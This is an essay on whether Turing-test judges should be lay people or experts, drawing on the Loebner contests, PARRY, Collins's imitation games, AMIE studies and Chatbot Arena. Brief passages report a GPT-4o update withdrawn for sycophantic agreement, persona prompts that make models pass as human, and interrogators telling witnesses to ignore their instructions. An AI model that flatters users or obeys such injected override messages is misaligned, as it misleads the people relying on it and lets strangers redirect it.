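In his 1952 broadcast, Turing said the jury should not include experts on machines, though people who know how language models write ought to be better at identifying one. He gave no reason there, but readers have inferred one from his other writings, mainly the last section of his 1948 report, "Intelligence as an emotional concept".

### The case for lay judges

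In his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", Turing wrote that our "own state of mind and training" matter as much as the object itself when we decide whether it is behaving intelligently. If we can explain and predict what it does, we feel little temptation to call it intelligent. Two people might therefore disagree about the same object because one had found out the rules it followed. Turing then described a chess experiment as a way to try this out.

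To get from there to a lay jury takes a few more steps:

1. People see less intelligence in something once they can explain and predict it.
2. Being explained doesn't make a thing any less intelligent.
3. Experts can explain machines, so they will tend to see less intelligence in a machine than it has.
4. A test of machine intelligence should therefore use judges who can't explain the machine.

The argument depends heavily on the second step, which Turing didn't defend in that passage. He never said which of the two people was right, and the one who has found out the rules may simply be better informed. Still, the step is plausible. If a neuroscientist could one day predict every move a chess player made, few of us would conclude that the player had never been thinking.

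Gonçalves connects the third step with what people now call the AI effect, the tendency to say that a task requires intelligence until a machine succeeds at it. He calls it the counterpart of the ELIZA effect, because it leads people to see too little in a machine rather than too much. Turing expected something like this in the 1952 broadcast, where he imagined people admitting that a machine could do a thing but refusing to call it thinking because its method looked rather base.

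The AI effect isn't limited to experts, though. Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, recall that Pascal's mechanical calculator astonished European academics because so few people could do arithmetic. As late as the Second World War, rapid mental calculation counted as evidence of intellectual talent. Almost nobody today thinks a pocket calculator is clever, though most of us couldn't explain how one works. Lay judges also stop seeing intelligence in a machine, though perhaps more slowly than experts do.

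Blinding also removes much of the problem, because an expert who doesn't know which witness is the machine can't mark it down for being one. In most of these tests she only has to say which witness is human, so her opinions about whether machines can think don't matter. But her expertise may let her recognise the machine by something unrelated to intelligence, such as a habit of punctuation. This seems a better reason to use lay judges than the worry about expert prejudice.

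In 1950 Turing predicted that by the end of the century "general educated opinion" would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Gonçalves draws on this prediction to suggest a further reason for using ordinary people as judges. If a machine passed with them, it would mark the moment when the public's view of machines had changed, which experts might be too close to notice.

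It's doubtful whether the test can show that jurors have changed their minds about machines. A juror who takes a hidden machine for a man hasn't changed her mind about machines, because she thinks she has been talking to a man. To find out what she thinks about machines, someone would have to tell her she had been talking to one and then ask her. Turing himself called it absurd to use a Gallup poll to settle whether machines can think.

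Diane Proudfoot gives the lay judge a larger role. On one view of colour, a tomato is red if it looks red to normal people in normal light, so the observers are part of what "red" means. Proudfoot thinks Turing treated intelligence similarly. On her reading, a machine thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in the actual world, in a game with no restriction on topics. A machine that fails may still be thinking, because Turing offered only a sufficient condition. But average judges are no longer just a convenient substitute for experts, since their response is part of the criterion.

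The comparison with colour also shows this reading's main weakness. A chemist who knows why a tomato is red still sees red, but someone who learns a machine's rules may, by Turing's own account, stop seeing intelligence in it. Proudfoot therefore needs a reason to treat the uninformed observer as the normal one. She answers the worry that such observers are gullible by pointing out that the three-party game makes them question a person as well, and that they should be about equally ready to read a mind into either witness. This deals with gullibility but doesn't show why the uninformed observer should be the norm.

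### The case against them

Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, stated the main objection as "People are easily fooled". He thought we are especially prone to read meaning into nonsense, such as newspaper horoscopes. He didn't regard this as a defect, because noticing faint patterns is a large part of how people learn and communicate. But it means that when a program fools a person, that is weak evidence about the program.

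Hayes and Ford complain instead that the rules of the game don't specify who the judge should be, although the result depends on her. A machine may pass because it is intelligent or because the judge wasn't clever enough to ask telling questions, and the result doesn't show which. They illustrate this with the game between a man and a woman. Research on language had found that American women tended to use more colour words than men, separating crimson from scarlet where a man would say red. A judge who knew this would look for it and catch a man who didn't know it.

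On this view, a machine that fools only people who are unfamiliar with it succeeds because of their ignorance. The point long predates computers. In one of Cicero's dialogues, a speaker mentions chicken farmers on Delos who could tell apart eggs that looked identical to everyone else. If most people can't distinguish two eggs, that shows a limit of their ability, and the farmers are better placed to judge whether the eggs differ.

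But the example of colour words also counts against relying on expert judges, because researchers can always look for another difference between men and women, or between people and machines, and each discovery makes these judges harder to fool. Hayes and Ford conclude that the game has no stable endpoint. If only the best-informed judge counts, a machine that passes could still fail later, when judges know more.

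### A machine that fools the public and not the researchers

Suppose a machine wins 50% of its three-party games when members of the public ask the questions, and 10% when researchers who study language models do. It passes under Turing's 1952 rule but fails under the chicken farmers' rule, so supporters of the two rules can accept the same results and still disagree about whether it passed.

I would want to know how the researchers identified the machine. If they noticed that it never begins a message with "and", the public's verdict seems fairer, because a thinking machine or person could easily have that habit. But if they told each witness a short story, changed one detail ten minutes later and asked what followed, and the machine couldn't account for the change, then they found a real weakness that the public missed only because nobody thought to ask.

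An experimenter could check this by telling a new group of lay judges what the researchers had looked for. If the new group then catches the machine as well, the machine originally passed only because its judges didn't know one fact. The experimenter would still have to decide whether that fact matters. The 50% figure is the relevant one for whether the machine could deceive a bank's customers, until they learn the trick, while the 10% figure is enough to show that its conversation differs from a person's.

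It also matters whether the researchers are better judges or only more suspicious. Shah and Warwick cite a 2009 experiment on true and false confessions by Albrechtsen, Meissner and Susa, who pointed to earlier work that found experienced police investigators no better than lay people at detecting deception. The investigators were more inclined to think that a statement was a lie, while lay people were more inclined to believe it. In signal detection terms, experience had changed the investigators' response bias but not their sensitivity. Machine experts might likewise catch more machines in a two-party test but also mistake more humans for machines. A three-party test with a forced choice guards against this.

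### How the Loebner contests chose their judges

The organisers of the first Loebner contest, in Boston in November 1991, took Turing's condition seriously. They advertised for judges in a newspaper's employment section, asked for little beyond an ability to type, and interviewed the applicants. Shieber, a referee at the contest, quotes their aim as finding people with "no special expertise in computer science". Some of the judges had nevertheless used a conversational program before, because they had tried ELIZA at their interviews, and more than one said afterwards that the contestants were disappointing by comparison.

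Ten judges each spoke to six programs and two hidden humans, for about seven minutes apiece. They ranked all eight from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people. Half of the judges put the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, on the human side. Its declared topic was "whimsical conversation", so its nonsensical replies fit the topic.

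In the best-known mistake, judges took Cynthia Clay, a hidden human who talked about Shakespeare, for a computer. Shieber reports that three judges did so, but he also quotes the organiser, Robert Epstein, who counted only two judges who mistook a human for a computer. At least one of the judges thought that no human would know so much about Shakespeare.

The lay judges were more accurate than some accounts suggest. Only eight of their 60 verdicts on programs were wrong, and three of the six programs fooled nobody. Using Shieber's figure for Clay, the judges were right in 69 of all 80 verdicts, or 86%. A judge who picked two of the eight participants as human at random would have been right about 63% of the time.

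Clay's case shows that even a little knowledge of machines can help a judge. Clay's judge assumed that computers know more than people do, which was wrong for conversation in 1991. Someone who had worked on such programs would have known that none of them could keep up an informed discussion of *Hamlet*. The same assumption would work much better today, unless a persona prompt instructed the model not to show expert knowledge.

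Shieber writes that people widely recognised that computer experts could easily tell the programs from the humans. The programs used ELIZA's old tricks, such as repeating a judge's sentence with the pronouns swapped, so that "aren't you?" came back as "aren't i?". But he gives no scores for experts, and it is easier to spot a trick from the audience than as a judge who must give a verdict.

The rules would have hampered an expert judge anyway, because they confined each conversation to one topic and forbade "trickery or guile". When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would expose his own program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether it came back later, and asking the same question several times. Both methods were against the rules.

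Later organisers chose judges differently. Education Week's *You Be The Judge* (1993) describes the third contest, in San Diego, where its editor and seven other people from the media took part, apparently as judges. By 2006 the panel included a professor of cybernetics, a professor of artificial intelligence, a barrister and a journalist. Children and teenagers joined the judges for the first time in 2008. The 2013 panel consisted of four professors, including the AI researcher Roger Schank, and a television presenter was a judge in 2014. In the last contest, in 2019, members of the public chatted with programs they knew to be programs, so the test was no longer blind.

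Nobody can use these contests to compare experts with lay people, because there are so few judges and the programs change every year. But the choice of judges can make a large difference to the rankings. In 2011 the organisers added four junior judges, who ranked the same four finalists as the adults. The adults put Rosette first and Tutor last, while the juniors put Rosette last and Tutor tied for first.

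The 30 judges in the 2014 Royal Society test were also a mixed group. Warwick and Shah call Turing's condition about experts important, but they recruited the judges through an open call, and the group included a professor of AI, a Fellow of the Royal Society, a member of the House of Lords and two actors. Before the 2008 contest, Shah and Warwick gave judges a questionnaire, hoping to learn whether some groups detect deception better than others. It covered gender, age range and first language, so it would not have shown whether knowledge of machines helped.

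### Knowledge that people report

After their three-party games, Jones and Bergen surveyed the students and the online workers about themselves and looked for answers that predicted who had picked the right witness. Knowledge of language models, frequency of chatbot use and age didn't predict this in either group. Among the online workers, accuracy was related to gender, to the number of games a person had completed and to how intelligent the person thought AI was, but none of these relationships held among the students. The students had some idea of how well they had done, but the online workers did not.

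Jones and Bergen take this to mean that the ability to tell people from machines is fairly evenly spread, even among people who do research with language models or talk to chatbots every day. The result is evidence against the idea that a little familiarity is enough to keep people from being fooled, but it is much weaker evidence about experts.

One difficulty is that people rated their own knowledge. A student who has read three articles about AI may give herself the same mark as someone who trains models for a living, or a higher one. Another is that each interrogator played only four games, which makes individual accuracy very noisy and could easily hide real differences in skill. A person who is right 60% of the time in the long run will get all four right in about 13% of cases, and at most one right in about 18%.

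The choice of machines may also have masked differences between judges. Two of the four games were against models with the persona, which was meant to suppress the habits that a regular chatbot user would recognize. Jones and Bergen call these analyses exploratory and propose recruiting experts in AI or psychology to see whether anyone can reliably tell the machines from people.

### Practice, training and tested skill

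Practice makes a much bigger difference when people read finished articles. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired people to read 300 non-fiction articles, say which ones an AI had written and explain why. Readers who seldom used language models did little better than guessing. The majority vote of five readers who often used them for writing was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, and most commercial and open-source detectors did worse. The five had no special training, and the researchers had paraphrased some of the articles or rewritten them with AI to make them look more human.

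The majority vote makes the individual readers look slightly more accurate than they are. If five people are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority vote will be right about 99% of the time. Turing's jury could also have become more accurate by pooling its verdicts, but he only asked what proportion of its members the machine fooled. Five is also a small sample, and frequent users who agree to detect AI writing for money may not be typical of frequent users.

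Even so, this is strong evidence that some people have the skill, and it's far from the null result in the exit surveys. Several things could explain the difference. An article runs to hundreds of words, while the persona kept most replies under five words. The frequent users relied partly on words that language models overuse, which are unlikely to appear in replies like "nah not really". They also used language models for writing, which involves reading a lot of machine prose closely. A person can use a chatbot daily for recipes without doing that, which may be why Zhao and colleagues found only a patchy advantage for regular chatbot users.

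Clark and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested whether brief training helps people tell human writing from stories, news articles and recipes by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Untrained readers were at chance. The researchers gave others detailed instructions, marked-up examples or pairs of texts to compare, and the best of these methods raised accuracy to only 55%.

Feedback seems to work better. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts, or at least learn when they can't*, Milička and colleagues (2025) showed 254 native Czech speakers pairs of Czech texts, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4o. They randomly assigned participants to learn whether they were right either after every pair or only at the end. Those who got immediate feedback became more accurate and better at judging their own accuracy, while those who had to wait made most of their mistakes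 when they felt surest.

The Czech study assigned feedback at random, so it is better evidence of cause than any comparison between frequent and infrequent users. Its result also fits that of Rathi and colleagues, whose student readers went through 50 transcripts without feedback and learned nothing. Many participants in the Czech study began with false ideas about how AI writes, for instance that its style would be stiff. Exposure alone doesn't correct such an idea, because a reader who mistakes a fluent machine text for a human one will count it as another example of fluent human writing.

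"Expert" can mean at least three things, which are only loosely related. A person may say she knows about language models, may have spent years reading what they write, or may have shown, on texts of known origin, that she can pick out the machine's. Turing's phrase, "expert about machines", doesn't closely match any of them. He probably had in mind the engineers and mathematicians who built computers, and someone can understand exactly how a language model calculates the next word without being able to recognize its prose.

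A strict test should use judges who have shown they can tell humans from machines. An experimenter could test many candidates and keep the best, but she would need to retest those on new examples before relying on them. If 100 people guess at ten pairs each, about one will get nine or ten right by luck.

A live interrogator has to ask good questions, which none of these readers had to do. Jones and Bergen suggest teaching people the approaches that worked best in their games, such as telling the witness to ignore its instructions. That would be easy to try, but it would also bring back the problem of the researchers and the public. A machine that obeys such a message has shown that it obeys strangers too readily, and a very intelligent machine might do that.

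### The Kurzweil-Kapor wager

The best-known attempt to write down a stricter test is a bet. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil $20,000, for charity, that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Because money depended on the result, they had to settle many details that Turing had left open.

Under their rules, a committee chooses three judges and three human witnesses. Each judge interviews the machine and all three humans for two hours each, eight hours in total. The judge then says whether each of the four is human and ranks them from least to most human. To pass, the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three humans.

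Two hours is eight times as long as the longer games that Jones and Bergen ran. It gives a judge time to return to an earlier answer, teach the witness something and see how the witness uses it, or wait for a contradiction. Choosing the judges removes the risk that the verdict comes from people who are bored or in a hurry. The ranking also helps, because a machine can't pass just because some judges call everyone human.

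The drawback is a very small sample. If a machine had a 30% chance of convincing any one judge of this kind, it would still convince at least two out of three about 22% of the time, so it could pass that part of the test by luck. A machine with an even chance would pass half of the time. The experimenter can learn a lot from long interviews about what three judges thought, but much less about how other judges would respond.

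The bet runs until the end of 2029. The passes that Jones and Bergen reported don't settle it, because their interrogators had at most 15 minutes and weren't specially chosen as judges.

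## Whether judges should know the subject

A judge who could recognise every language model by its punctuation might still not know whether one of them had given good medical advice. Her knowledge of machines helps her identify what a witness is, but she could assess its advice better if she also knew medicine.

A judge's knowledge of the field matters more in a test of skill because such a test often has no answer key. When Ruth, the invented bus driver, says which of her partners is human, the experimenter already knows the answer and can count her mistakes. When she says which of two doctors gave better advice, her opinion becomes the result, and the experimenter can't tell from the data that she may be a poor judge of medicine.

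Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, suggest using subject experts as judges and making the human witness an expert too, such as a professional programmer. They didn't try this themselves, and recruited their judges from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. But psychiatrists had judged a program in their own field more than 50 years earlier.

### Psychiatrists and an artificial patient

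PARRY, the program behind McCarthy's joke about the humming typewriter, imitated a patient with paranoia. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, built it with colleagues. As Colby and Hilf (1972) describe in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...*, PARRY searched each typed sentence for signs of hostility or kindness and adjusted three numbers, for fear, anger and mistrust. An insult such as "You are mentally ill" raised anger, a threat raised fear, and either one raised mistrust. Kind or neutral remarks lowered all three. PARRY then chose a ready-made reply from a list that suited the current numbers. If it recognised nothing in the sentence, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with the topic or changed the subject.

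Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real patient by teletype. Colby and Hilf wanted ordinary psychiatric questions, so they didn't tell the interviewers that one of the two was a program. They then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one patient in each pair was a computer model, and asked which. They repeated this with 100 computer scientists, who might know less about patients but more about programs.

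Colby also tried a much worse program, which he describes in a draft book chapter, *Validation* (1974). It used PARRY's sentences but picked them at random, whatever the interviewer had said. These are the results from everyone who replied:

| Judges | Program | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 41 psychiatrists | PARRY | 21 (51%) |
| 67 computer scientists | PARRY | 32 (48%) |
| 69 psychiatrists | Random version | 34 (49%) |

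No judge did better than guessing, even against a program that ignored the questions. Colby concluded that if such a poor model can pass a test, the test is weak.

PARRY's role as a mentally ill patient excused its failures to answer, just as ELIZA's role as a therapist had excused its ignorance. In one interview, PARRY brought up the underworld, and the psychiatrist asked, "How do you mean?" PARRY replied, "Shouldn't I be?", which makes no sense. The psychiatrist remarked that the question hadn't worked too well. When a later reply also missed the point, he called it a non sequitur but suggested that the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly.

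Expertise may have made this worse, because a psychiatrist has seen real patients dodge questions and can easily think of a reason why. But expertise can't be the whole explanation, since the computer scientists did no better.

Psychiatrists could see differences when Colby asked about something they knew. He sent paired transcripts to another 400 psychiatrists and had them rate individual replies for qualities such as anger, delusions and failure to understand language. PARRY scored significantly higher than the patients on six of the twelve qualities, including bizarreness and failure to understand, while the patients scored higher on delusions. The random version also stood out as bizarre and uncomprehending. So psychiatrists could tell that its replies were strange, but they couldn't identify the machine that way because they expected a patient to be somewhat strange too.

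Colby concluded that experts should rate specific qualities instead of guessing who is human. That seems right for anyone trying to improve a program, since they can learn what to fix from a finding that PARRY misunderstands questions, but not from knowing that 51% of the judges' guesses were correct.

The result is weaker evidence on whether PARRY could have fooled a determined expert. The judges couldn't ask their own questions, and the interviewers had no reason to ask questions meant to expose a machine. An assistant corrected the interviewers' typing errors before PARRY received their messages. The judges were comparing PARRY with only three real patients, one of whom was interviewed six times. Colby and Hilf admitted that PARRY would fail if the interviewers were experts in both psychiatry and computing. Colby later let ten psychiatrists question both a patient and PARRY themselves,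 and five identified the program correctly, but ten judges are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### A sociologist among physicists

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans turned the imitation game into a test of people. In their version, the judge and one witness belong to the same group, and the other witness is an outsider pretending to belong. For instance, a blind judge might question a blind person and a sighted person who claims to be blind. The judge makes up the questions, and everyone communicates in writing.

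Collins and Evans wanted to measure what they call interactional expertise. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), they define it as the ability to talk about a practice as its practitioners do. People acquire it by talking with practitioners over a long time, and they don't need to be able to do the work themselves. Someone who can do the work has contributory expertise. A sports coach who never played the sport might have interactional expertise without contributory expertise, and so might the manager of a large engineering project.

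Their boldest claim is that, in principle, talk alone can make an outsider so fluent that no test using only language could distinguish her from a practitioner. The idea came partly from an argument about AI, in which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that computers couldn't be intelligent without bodies. One of his critics cited Madeleine, a woman almost totally disabled from birth who spoke fluently. Collins accepted that she had learned the language without the usual physical experience. He still thought computers couldn't be intelligent, but his reason was that they couldn't grow up in a society.

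Collins's best example was himself. He had spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space from violent events such as colliding stars. He couldn't do their calculations or help build their equipment, but he could follow their arguments and join in. A physicist asked him and a specialist in the field seven technical questions. Nine other specialists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one was from Collins. Seven couldn't tell which set was his, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

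He had some help. The rules banned mathematical questions, nobody asked personal ones, and editors removed obvious signs of style. The game was meant to test whether he understood the physics well enough to discuss it, and he would have failed an ordinary physics exam.

Why should the judge be an insider? She has to know which questions an outsider would find hard, and then recognise a good answer. Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, reports a second game that tested the markers as well as the witnesses. Four kinds of people answered eight new questions, and four kinds marked the shuffled answers without names. The highest possible mark was 32:

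| Who answered | Marks from 4 specialists | Marks from 2 informed social scientists | Marks from 2 other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Other physicists and astronomers | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Informed social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The specialists gave clearly higher marks to people who knew the field than to people who didn't. The "informed" social scientists knew Collins's research and this kind of test. The social scientists without that background gave physicists and bluffers roughly the same marks.

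General scientific training helped judges surprisingly little in telling specialists from others. Collins later asked an optical physicist and a particle physicist to mark the answers. On average they gave the specialists 22 and everyone else 18, and one of them barely separated the groups. With so few markers, the exact numbers mean little, but strict or lenient marking can't easily explain the difference between the first and last columns.

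An expert's knowledge can also go out of date. One question was why anyone would build a detector underground. Collins marked the physicists down because they hadn't given what he thought was the main reason, that wind changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the mirrors. He had been right ten years earlier, but he had missed physicists' later finding that small seismic ripples in the ground mattered more.

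The claim that only insiders can judge is too strong for some subjects. Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, asked blind and sighted people to describe crossing a street, once honestly and once pretending to be the other. Other people then judged the descriptions one at a time:

| Judges | Sensitivity (*d′*) to sighted people posing as blind | Sensitivity (*d′*) to blind people posing as sighted |
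|---|---|---|
| 46 blind people | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| 39 sighted mobility specialists | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 136 other sighted people | 0.44 | 0.67 |

For a judge who favours neither answer, a *d′* of 0.94 means being right about 68% of the time, and 0.44 means about 59%. Blind and sighted people were each the best judges of who really belonged to their own group, which is good evidence that belonging to a group helps.

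But sighted people with little experience of blindness did better than chance at spotting sighted pretenders. They may have had an easy clue, because the genuine descriptions averaged 338 words and the fake ones 184. The specialists, who teach blind people to get around safely, scored between the other two groups. Their advantage over ordinary sighted people wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08), so it's unclear from the study how much such work teaches a judge.

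Insiders also judge work by its author's reputation, which a blind test hides. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper claiming to have linked gravitational waves to bursts of gamma rays. To an outsider, it looked as if it might win a Nobel Prize. Collins asked around and found that none of the physicists had read it, because Weber had lost his credibility with them. Anonymity protects a specialist from prejudice, but it also removes information she normally uses to decide what deserves attention.

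### Specialists and actors rate the same consultations

AMIE is a language model that Google trained to interview patients and suggest diagnoses. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared it with 20 primary care doctors in 159 invented cases. In each case, an actor playing the patient consulted AMIE and a doctor by text chat, in random order and without knowing which was which. Both were told not to reveal whether they were human. Each then listed the most likely diagnoses and proposed a plan.

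The actors rated the conversations. For each case, three specialist doctors, also blind, rated both the conversations and the plans. They had the case notes, including the correct diagnosis, so they could check against a known answer for part of their rating.

The specialists rated AMIE significantly better than the doctors on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors did so on 25 of 26. AMIE did not differ significantly from the doctors on the specialists' other two measures, which were whether it made things up and whether it sent patients for further care when it should. Both matter for safety, and a patient would have trouble judging either.

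The agreement between the actors and the specialists is weaker evidence than it seems that lay people can rate medical advice about as well as specialists. One reason is that the actors weren't really lay people. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, the 2024 preprint by Tu, Palepu and colleagues, calls them lay raters but reports that they were medical students, doctors in training and nurse practitioners. They also rated mostly manner, such as politeness, listening and honesty, and didn't score the list of diagnoses. In addition, AMIE wrote longer and more structured replies than the doctors, which could have impressed both groups. The 2025 paper suggests that this may explain some of the empathy ratings.

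In another of its experiments, the researchers gave AMIE the doctors' transcripts and asked it for diagnoses. By an automated measure, these diagnoses were about as accurate as those from its own interviews, and more accurate than the doctors'. So AMIE was roughly equal to the doctors at getting information from patients and better at interpreting it. A patient sees the questions but not the reasoning that follows, so she could rate every conversation fairly and still miss the main difference between AMIE and the doctors.

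Later text-based studies mostly found the same pattern. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), 18 specialists rated a version of AMIE that could read images and documents higher on average than doctors at interpreting them. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026), Liévin, Palepu and colleagues tested a newer version against 21 doctors on 100 cases, each with three visits. Specialists found AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95% of first visits, compared with 72% for the doctors.

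Liévin and colleagues also had specialists and actors rate how well AMIE and the doctors managed each case, on up to ten qualities. Across combinations of quality, visit and type of rater, the median share of cases was about half for ties, 47% for AMIE wins and 7% for wins by the doctors (these are separate medians, so they needn't add up to 100%). Specialists and actors both tended to prefer AMIE. But only specialists rated three of the ten qualities, including knowledge of the illness and predicting its course. The researchers apparently didn't expect the actors to judge those, which seems sensible.

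In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE talked to real patients at a primary care clinic, and both the patients and clinicians rated the conversations. Most ratings were favourable, but clinicians tended to be more positive than patients on the questions both groups answered. Patients were most often neutral about whether AMIE was honest and whether it would keep their information confidential. A clinician reading the transcript can judge the quality of AMIE's questions but not whether the patient trusted it.

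AMIE's advantage in manner may also have depended on text. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), patient actors scored AMIE and doctors on video from 0 to 1:

| What the actors rated | AMIE on video | Doctors on video |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Putting the patient at ease | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Listening | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Assessing the condition | 0.91 | 0.81 |

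Only the last difference was statistically significant (p = 0.045). The doctors could use their voices and faces again, and AMIE no longer beat them on these measures of manner. The versions of AMIE and the cases differed between studies, so the channel may not be the only reason. Liévin and colleagues also point out that raters are much harder to blind once they can see and hear the witness, and a label alone can change a rating.

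### Blind votes from the public

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, lets anyone who visits its website judge language models. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in 2023. A visitor types any request, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the answer she prefers or for a tie. She sees the models' names only after voting. No human takes part as a witness, so the votes measure preference, not humanness.

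The site turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for rating competitors from the results of their contests. Each model gets a score, and the scores predict how often one will beat another:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

If model A's score is 100 points higher than model B's, A should win 64% of the votes between them. A computer finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes, so two models can be ranked even if they were never compared directly. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A is 200 points above C and should beat it about 76% of the time.

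In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues compared public voters' judgments with those of experts, graduate students who judged pairs of answers blind and looked up the facts. The experts agreed with the public in 72% to 83% of cases and with each other in 79% to 90%. The public did well, but the comparisons matched a strong model, GPT-4-Turbo, with much weaker ones, which makes agreement easier. If a voter and an expert each picked the stronger model 80% of the time for unrelated reasons, they would still agree 68% of the time.

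Length and formatting can sway public voters. In 2024 the organisers added differences in both to the Bradley–Terry calculation, to estimate how models would rank if their answers looked alike. Length had the largest effect. Some small models that wrote long, neatly formatted answers fell in the adjusted ranking, while other models, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rose. The adjustment is only approximate, since a long answer may be better because it explains more.

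A company can also build a model to suit the voters. In April 2025 Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. It reached second place, but the public version later ranked far lower. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before that launch. A company that tries many versions and publishes the best is partly selecting for whatever voters like.

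Flattery is harder to correct for than length, because nobody can simply count it. The clearest example comes from outside the Arena. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too eager to agree with people. According to OpenAI, users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, and the company released it even though some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. Those testers were experts on models rather than on medicine or law, but they had noticed a problem that a count of approving users didn't show. A person who enjoys hearing that her business plan is brilliant will vote for the model that praises it, and she may not learn until much later that the praise was wrong.

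### A machine joins the mathematicians

All of these tests ask people to act as judges for a short time. According to a January 2026 report by the Arabic news site Elaph, the philosopher Markus Pantsar instead proposes adding an AI system to an existing community, such as an online group of mathematicians, without telling its members. After some time, the experimenter would check whether the members had discovered that it was a machine.

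Pantsar objects that the Turing test puts too much weight on fooling a judge. He argues that intelligent behaviour can include deception, but that deception isn't central to it. He thinks intelligence should be assessed in the settings where people use it, and that his own test would encourage developers to make systems useful. His test still involves some deception, since the members of the group don't know that the newcomer is a machine.

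The proposal has advantages for testing a skill. Mathematicians in such a group would be subject experts, and they would have weeks to see whether the newcomer's ideas led anywhere. They would also ask what they needed to know for their own work, so the experimenter wouldn't have to invent good questions. Collins's years among the physicists were a little like this, except that the physicists knew he was a sociologist.

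Still, going undetected is an odd measure of mathematical skill. A dull machine that posts once a month could go unnoticed for years, while a brilliant one might give itself away by answering too fast. The PARRY interviews had a similar weakness, because people who don't know they are in a test have no reason to look for a machine. The experimenter would also need to ask about several members, including humans. If she asked only about the newcomer, she would prompt suspicion of it, and she wouldn't learn how often mathematicians wrongly suspect each other.

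It would be more informative to ask the members what the newcomer had contributed before asking what it was. They could say whether its proofs were correct and whether they would want to work with it again. A group of lay people could say whether they would want to work with a friendly newcomer again, but not whether its proofs were correct.

The members would also be giving their time to an experiment they hadn't agreed to join, and some would reasonably be angry when they found out. Pantsar expects machines to become impossible to tell from people, and argues that showing this would support laws requiring AI systems to identify themselves. Such laws would presumably make his test illegal without an exemption.

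### Advice that sounds good

Suppose Ruth has had a dry cough for a month and asks two hidden doctors about it. The first is warm, explains everything clearly and suggests honey and rest. The second is brisk, but asks whether she has recently started taking blood pressure tablets, because some of them cause a cough.

Ruth is the best judge of which doctor she understood, which one made her feel hurried and which one she would go back to. These judgments matter in medicine because a patient who doesn't trust her doctor may leave out a symptom or ignore the advice. The clinic study suggests that specialists can't simply make these judgments for her. She is also a good judge of anything she can check, such as a recipe after cooking it or directions after following them.

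A judge without medical training is poor at telling whether a diagnosis is right, a confident detail is invented, or a precise-looking plan is safe. Clear writing and a sympathetic tone can make answers seem better than they are. If such judges all miss the same errors, even a thousand votes would only give a very exact estimate of which doctor people prefer, without showing whose advice is more accurate.

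Omissions are the hardest for her to notice. If she had seen only the first doctor, she could not have told from the conversation that a question was missing. A specialist reading the same chat would look for the question about tablets and mark the doctor down for not asking it.

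## From indistinguishable conversation to intelligence

Even if no judge of any kind could tell a machine from a person, it would be a further step to say that the machine thinks. The usual argument for taking that step without looking inside the machine has three premises and a conclusion:

1. We credit other people with thought because of how they behave, and especially how they talk.
2. We should hold machines to the same standard.
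3. A machine that passes a blind conversational test talks as people do.
4. So we should credit that machine with thought, whatever is inside it.

Turing had something like this in mind when he wrote in 1950 of "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Jones and Bergen put his point as a challenge: if we can't tell the two witnesses apart, we have no grounds for calling only one of them intelligent. "Intelligent" here means able to think at all, not cleverer than average.

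Shieber (2004) compares the test with measuring a stick. To find out whether a stick is a metre long, we hold it against something that is, and it doesn't matter what either is made of. This works because only length is in question. The objections are about whether conversation is enough to compare two thinkers.

### What we know about other people

One problem with the first premise is that we know more about other people than how they talk. Each of us knows from our own case that a creature with a human brain and upbringing can think. Other people have that kind of brain and upbringing and a machine doesn't, so perhaps its conversation should count for less as evidence of thought.

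People credited one another with thought long before they knew what brains did, which counts against requiring a human brain for intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block rejects Turing's test as a criterion of intelligence, but an example in his *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) also counts against this requirement. Suppose we met Martians, learned their languages and enjoyed their films, and then discovered that their minds worked by very different mechanisms from ours. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that they weren't intelligent after all.

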